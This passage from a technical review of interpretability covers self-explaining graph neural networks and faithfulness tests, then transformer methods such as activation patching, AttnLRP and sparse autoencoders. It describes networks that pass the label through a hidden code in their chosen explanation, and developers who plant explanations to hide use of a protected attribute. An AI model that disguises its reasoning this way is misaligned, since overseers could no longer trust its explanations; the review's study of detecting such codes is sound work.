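The result above assumes an honest classifier. But the extractor and classifier train together, and nothing prevents them from agreeing on a code. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* gives a simple example. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and its label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, both unconnected. A self-explaining GNN can work as follows:

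| Graph | Extractor selects | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blue, 2 red, 1 green, 1 violet | Violet | Positive |
| 2 blue, 4 red, 1 green, 1 violet | Green | Negative |

The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation is always a green or a violet node. Both colours occur in every graph, so the presence of either can't distinguish the classes. The extractor does the counting and passes the answer to the classifier through its choice of node. Swapping the two colours would work equally well. This is a more extreme form of the leakage in concept bottlenecks.

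Azzolin and colleagues proved that such solutions reach the lowest possible loss in GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs. The proof assumes that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing and that it selects at least one node. In the example, a classifier that used the real pattern could not reach a lower loss, because a single blue node is the smallest graph with more blue than red. When the real pattern is larger, the code can reach a lower loss than selecting the pattern itself. In GSAT with $r = 0.5$, selecting all five nodes of a house adds a penalty of 5 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5 before multiplying by $\lambda$, whereas signalling "house" with one node adds 0.69.

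#### How often tests detect it

A developer can also cause this failure deliberately, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, for example to hide a network's use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues used networks with planted explanations to benchmark faithfulness tests, since a good test should reject nearly all of those explanations.

The example shows why existing tests often failed to do this. If only the green node remains, the graph has no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie. The prediction stays negative, so Fid- is perfect. Deleting edges doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes.

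Their extension sufficiency test (EST) keeps the explanation and adds back varying parts of the rest of the graph. If any of the resulting graphs gets a different prediction, the explanation was not sufficient. For the positive graph above, EST might leave out only two of the blue nodes. The violet node is still there, but the prediction changes to negative, so EST rejects the explanation.

The table gives the share of planted explanations that each test rejected, using up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. The ranges cover GSAT, DIR and SMGNN.

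| Test | Red and blue nodes | Handwritten digits | Mutagenic molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Robust Fid- | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

EST is the most reliable of these, but on two of the four datasets it missed roughly half the explanations. Testing more altered graphs raised its rejection rate to about 65%.

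EST can also reject a faithful explanation, since an altered graph may get a different prediction just because it is unlike the training data. It can't detect irrelevant parts of an explanation either, so an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes.

#### In ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three designs normally, with settings that favour small explanations. EST rejected these shares of the results:

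| Design | Red and blue nodes | Handwritten digits | Mutagenic molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 59.3% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 0.0% |
| SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 75.2% | 4.3% |
| DIR | 70.2% | – | – | 49.5% |

(DIR's accuracy on the digits and molecules was too low for the test to mean much.)

SMGNN classified the digits with 87% accuracy but highlighted background pixels, and DIR's explanations for film reviews included punctuation. On the red and blue graphs, SMGNN and DIR selected green and violet nodes without being trained to. The theorem does not cover DIR, but keeping only 1% of each graph led it to the same solution.

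The low rejection rates have different causes. GSAT found the digits, and SMGNN picked out emotional words in the reviews, but GSAT's rate on the reviews was 0% because it selected the entire text. A rejection rate is therefore informative only when reported with the size of the explanations.

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already found limitations in both self-explainable GNNs and the metrics used to evaluate their faithfulness.

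### Explanations that change on a second run

If a subgraph contains everything the network used, the network should select the same subgraph again when run on it alone. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why this often fails. The extractor scores each edge from the states of its two nodes, and those states depend on messages from neighbours. The first explanation weakens some of these messages, which changes the states and therefore the scores. The scores of many irrelevant edges change, while edges in the known pattern mostly keep theirs.

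Their correction uses this difference. If an edge scores $m$ on the first run and its score changes by $\Delta$ on the second, the new score is

$$\max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.9 and then 0.4, and a relevant one 0.8 and then 0.78. With $\eta = 1$, their corrected scores are 0.45 and 0.78, which puts them in the right order. The correction brought explanations closer to the known patterns in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points of AUC, for about 5% more computation. Its effect on Fid- was mixed.

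Explanations also vary between networks trained with different seeds. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace this to a penalty that is too weak to exclude irrelevant edges, and recommend averaging several networks. Averaging five networks takes five times as much computation. However, in one experiment with SMGNN, a very strong penalty reduced accuracy from about 96% to 81%. Strong penalties also favor solutions that signal the label with a single node.

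Consistency doesn't rule out signalling. In the red and blue example, the extractor selects the green node again when given only that node, so the explanation is perfectly consistent.

### Can these designs be defended?

The theorem about signalling shows only what may happen, and training sometimes finds good explanations. GSAT found them for the digits, but the same design failed on the molecules with similar settings. In both cases, accuracy did not indicate whether the explanations were good.

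Better training may help. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, fine-tune networks to reproduce their own explanations and report better results on several measures. Another method, from work on text, adds a network that is trained to predict the label from whatever the extractor left out. The extractor then has to include all the useful evidence, so a lone violet node would no longer be enough. However, this also encourages it to include redundant and spurious evidence, and DIR, which has a similar safeguard, still failed. Training the extractor on explanations that people have marked as correct doesn't solve the problem either, because Azzolin and colleagues showed that such a network can produce highly plausible explanations while also relying on attributes missing from them.

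A more promising approach is to remove the separate extractor. A B-cos GNN has no module that can read the whole graph and then pass on a single node, so users don't have to trust a hidden first stage. Its contribution scores still need testing, because an input with a score of zero can influence the output.

Rudin's case against post hoc explanation doesn't depend on any of these designs, and it remains strong where a model is simple enough to read in full. A GNN with an extractor isn't that simple, because the extractor is itself an ordinary GNN, and how it selects nodes is as hidden as the workings of any other network. Its explanations therefore need the same tests as post hoc ones, and the altered graphs have to go through the extractor as well as the classifier. A test that gives the selected subgraph only to the classifier can't fail, because the classifier already made its prediction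 from that subgraph.

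## Using these methods on transformers

Large language models are transformers, and transformers now compete with CNNs at image recognition. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word pieces in a text and small square patches in an image. Each token has a list of numbers called its state. Attention layers move information between tokens, and small neural networks (MLPs) between these layers process each token separately.

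An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Leaving out some scaling, a head computes for token $i$

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,W_V h_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\big(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_j\big)$$

where $h_j$ is the state of token $j$ and the three matrices are learned. The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose three tokens hold the values 1, 2 and 3, $W_V$ is 1, and the first token's weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The head's output for that token is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75.

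The transformer adds this output to the token's old state, which gives 2.75. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the token's starting state and the outputs of all layers so far.

### Attention as message passing

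The formula for $o_i$ is a message-passing step in which token $j$ sends $w_{ij}W_V h_j$ to token $i$. If the sum covers only a node's neighbours, the result is essentially a GAT. If it covers all tokens, the network passes messages on a complete graph, where an edge connects every pair of nodes. Joshi (2025) sets out this equivalence in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*.

The comparison is of limited use for explanation because every node in a complete graph is connected to every other, which leaves no structure to explain. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same three nodes and the same edges. Transformers therefore add information about position, often to each token's starting state, where methods that score only edges miss it.

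The receptive field is no longer a useful check either, because after one layer any token can have influenced any other (or any later one, in most language models). Scoring walks also becomes much harder, because with 1,000 tokens and four layers, 10¹² walks end at each token.

### What carried over

| On CNNs and GNNs | On transformers | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Activation patching | The replacement comes from a second input |
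| Gradient × input | Attribution patching | The scores belong to internal signals |
| LRP | LRP with extra rules | Attention and normalisation need their own rules |
| Masks on messages | Masks on connections between heads and MLPs | A connection links parts of the network, not parts of the input |
| Synthesised images | Searches for token sequences, or real text | Gradient ascent can't change a word gradually |
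| Weights between channels | Heads, then SAE and transcoder features | Single channels of the residual stream have no special meaning |

Text has no obvious equivalent of the grey square used to cover part of an image. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with one from a run on a similar input, such as "The capital of Italy is" for "The capital of France is". The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart. A variant called path patching limits the replacement to one route through the network. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), this separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components.

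Masks carried over easily because the residual stream is a sum. The input to a component $d$ contains one term for each earlier component $u$, so each term can have its own gate:

$$\text{input}_d = h_0 + \sum_u \big[g_{ud}\,o_u + (1-g_{ud})\,o_u'\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting state, $o_u$ is the output of $u$ and $o_u'$ is its replacement, which plays the same role as GraphMask's learned vector. A transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, has about 11,600 such connections. One can close the gates one at a time, as long as the model's output stays about the same, or train them all together by gradient descent.

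Of these methods, feature visualisation works least well on language models. Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, but text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed this way. Trying every input is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Researchers therefore rely mostly on real text that activates a feature strongly. GNNs pose the same problem because graph edges are also discrete. Vision transformers take pixels as input, so gradient ascent still works on them.

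### New rules for LRP

Gradient times input fails in a transformer because each layer normalises a token's state before using it, which is a separate problem from saturation. Suppose a layer divides the state by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the output is the first number, 0.6. Gradient times input gives the two inputs scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 rather than 0.6. The scores add up to 0 for any input, because scaling the input by a positive number doesn't change the output.

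*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified normalisation and attention heads as the two places where conservation fails. It fixes this by treating the divisor and the attention weights as constants. In the example, the first input then gets 0.6 and the second gets 0. The change is easy to code because the method is still gradient times input, with the gradient blocked at those two points.

With constant attention weights, though, a token gets no credit for directing attention to another token. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore divide the relevance between the attention weight and the value it multiplies. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. Gradient times input would give each factor 2, which counts the product twice, whereas AttnLRP gives each factor 1. The weight's share then passes back through the softmax to the scores $x_i$:

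$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{w_i} - w_i\sum_j R_{w_j}\Big)$$

Suppose two scores are 1.1 and 0, so their softmax weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The scores then receive relevances of 0.27 and 0, and the constant term in the linear approximation absorbs the rest. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the scores now receive 0.52 and −0.25. The split therefore depends on the choice of zero point, as it does under gradient times input, where black pixels receive no relevance because their value is 0.

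Achtibat and colleagues report that their method gives more faithful attributions than earlier methods on vision transformers and on language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and needs about as much computation as one backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that the method can also be implemented as gradient times input by changing only the product, normalisation and activation layers.

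*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored whole heads by stopping the backward pass of relevance partway. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined the relevance of each attention weight with its gradient and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) applied this product only to the heads it identified as important.

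The LRP rules are still changing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP gives different results from removing tokens one at a time. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier rules assigned no relevance to position, which again breaks conservation.

### From channels to heads and features

In a CNN, ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives the network a reason to align features with channels. The residual stream has no such step. If one layer writes to the stream with the matrix $W_O$ and a later one reads from it with $W_I$, the direct connection between them is $W_I W_O$. Rotating the stream by a matrix $R$ changes nothing, provided that both layers change to match:

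$$(W_I R^\top)(R\,W_O) = W_I W_O$$

If we ignore normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues do, this argument implies that there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to represent anything by itself.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" started with attention heads in small transformers without MLPs. Each head has two parts that researchers can study separately. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head takes information from, and $W_V$ and an output matrix determine what information it moves. The paper also describes induction heads, found in two-layer models, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter" after the next "Harry".

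Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLPs. MLPs are also harder to trace through the stream, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs combined have about 100 times as many units as the stream has dimensions. Later work therefore describes the stream with SAE features or uses transcoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features, so unlike an SAE, it approximates what the MLP computes.

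### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights can be used as attributions with no extra computation, but they don't measure a token's full contribution to the attention output. That contribution is the weight multiplied by the token's value vector, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero contributes nothing.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not on transformers. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They also searched for different attention weights that gave the same output. For one negative review, the network put most weight on "waste", but moving that weight to "was" left the prediction unchanged.

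In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets. A recurrent network's state at "was" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on that state doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. The same applies to transformers after the first layer and to Grad-CAM scores on graphs.

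Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to compute the weights for all texts with one set of parameters. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. Giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960.

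Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. To compare the original and alternative weights, they gave each set to a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On the anaemia dataset, one of four, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

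This shows that attention usually carries useful information about which words matter for the task, but not that the original network relied on those words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train such alternatives for question answering and inference tasks, so the original objection may apply mainly to simple classification.

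#### Attention in GATs

Studies of GNN explainers often average a GAT's attention weights over its layers and use the result as a weak baseline. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, showed that the averaging causes much of the weakness. In their example, an edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The first message then has to pass through the target's link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is

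$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

The average would be 0.575. Now suppose an edge two steps away has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is higher, at 0.9, but its second-layer message can't reach the target because no layers remain. If its first-layer message then passes through a weight of 0.25, the edge's score is only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

On Cora, a citation network, these scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the drop in predicted probability when Shin and colleagues reduced an edge's attention. The correlation for averages was 0.18. With GATv2, however, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.10. The test may be partly responsible, because it sets an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax, which raises the edge's weight if the score was negative.

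### Attention graphs

In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use a similar product to study graph transformers, which apply attention to the nodes of a graph. They average the attention matrices of all heads in each layer and multiply the results across layers. If node i gives node j a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and j gives node k a weight of 0.4 in the first, the path through j adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the link from k to i. They keep only the strong links to form an attention graph, which they compare with the input graph on seven datasets.

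When every node could attend to every other without restriction, the two graphs hardly matched, with an F1 score below 4% for recovering the original edges on every dataset. In a version that favoured nearby nodes, the score was between 28% and 86%. The low scores are not very surprising, because the unrestricted version's update rule has no term for the edges. That version could have recovered them only from the node features.

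On graphs where linked nodes tend to have different labels, the two versions reached similar accuracy with very different attention patterns. In the version that favored nearby nodes, nodes attended mostly to themselves, while in the unrestricted version, all nodes attended to a few "reference nodes". El and colleagues suggest that the network classifies nodes by comparing them with these reference nodes.

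That is still a hypothesis, since an attention graph shows where information could flow but not what the network does with it. The product of the attention matrices also leaves out the residual stream, which carries each node's own state forward without attention. The networks had at most two layers and two heads.

### Circuits in vision transformers

Vision transformers allow the closest comparison with CNNs because both do the same task. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which traced the curve circuit mentioned earlier, is the broadest study so far. It trained SAEs on every layer of three models, and 6,600 features were labelled by hand. As in CNNs, early features respond to colours and lines, and late ones to objects. The curve detectors in the second layer together cover all orientations.

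Some differences between transformer and convolutional features come from the architecture. One early transformer feature responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lines up with the grid of patches, whereas a convolutional filter can detect a corner at any pixel position. Other transformer features respond to a position, such as a particular row of the image. A convolutional filter can't do this by itself, except near the borders, because it applies the same weights everywhere.

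The study builds circuits by working backwards from the class, keeping the features in each layer that contribute most to those already selected. It averages over all patches, so the circuit doesn't show which parts of the image were involved. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting them raised the circuits' faithfulness from 74% to 94%. Circuits built from single channels reached only 61%.

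One circuit showed that the model used graffiti to recognise freight cars. Removing such spurious features for seven classes improved the model's ability to tell the real object from the spurious cue alone. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, while its accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced the MLPs themselves. A cross-layer transcoder rebuilds the output of the MLP in layer $j$ from sparse features $z_i$ in that layer and all earlier ones:

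$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\,W^{i \to j}$$

They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an image from one extra token that collects information from the patches. These are the accuracies on 100 ImageNet classes:

| MLP outputs replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| All layers, extra token only | 80.9% |
| Last two layers, all tokens | 80.6% |
| All layers, all tokens | 68.9% |

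The transcoder's outputs closely resembled the originals in every layer, but small errors accumulated over twelve layers. Replacing only the extra token's outputs is an easier test, because most of the image processing happens in the patches. Setting the extra token's outputs to zero would show how much they matter.

Neither study explains attention. The first bypasses it by connecting features in neighbouring layers, and the second leaves it unchanged. Nobody appears to have rebuilt a vision transformer's curve detector by hand, as researchers did with InceptionV1's.

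### Familiar problems with testing

Many of the problems with testing explanations of CNNs and GNNs also arise with transformers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect several examples in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The result of activation patching can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and which output they measure, just as an occlusion score depends on the fill and integrated gradients depend on the baseline. Running a patching experiment with two kinds of corruption is equivalent to running integrated gradients with two baselines.

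Redundancy also hides important parts of a transformer. When researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss. If a head contributes 1 to a logit and later heads add 0.7 after it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.3. Removing a single head can therefore underestimate its importance, just as covering one of a cat's ears in an image underestimates that ear's.

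A network may also represent something without using it. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require. Similarly, a CNN had aircraft features that hardly affected its output when removed. Only an intervention can reveal that a network doesn't use a feature it represents.

Circuits need random controls as much as heat maps do. In the residual replacement study, removing the selected features from the standard vision transformer scored 99.6% on a measure of how much of the output was lost. Removing random features scored 78.1%, so a score of 80% would be little better than random. Random circuits scored only 30% on faithfulness, so faithfulness is the more informative test.

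Two SAEs trained on the same activations may find different features, just as retraining a self-explaining GNN can change its explanations. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the two sets of features still cover much the same directions overall. But a claim about a single feature needs to be checked on a second SAE trained with a different seed.
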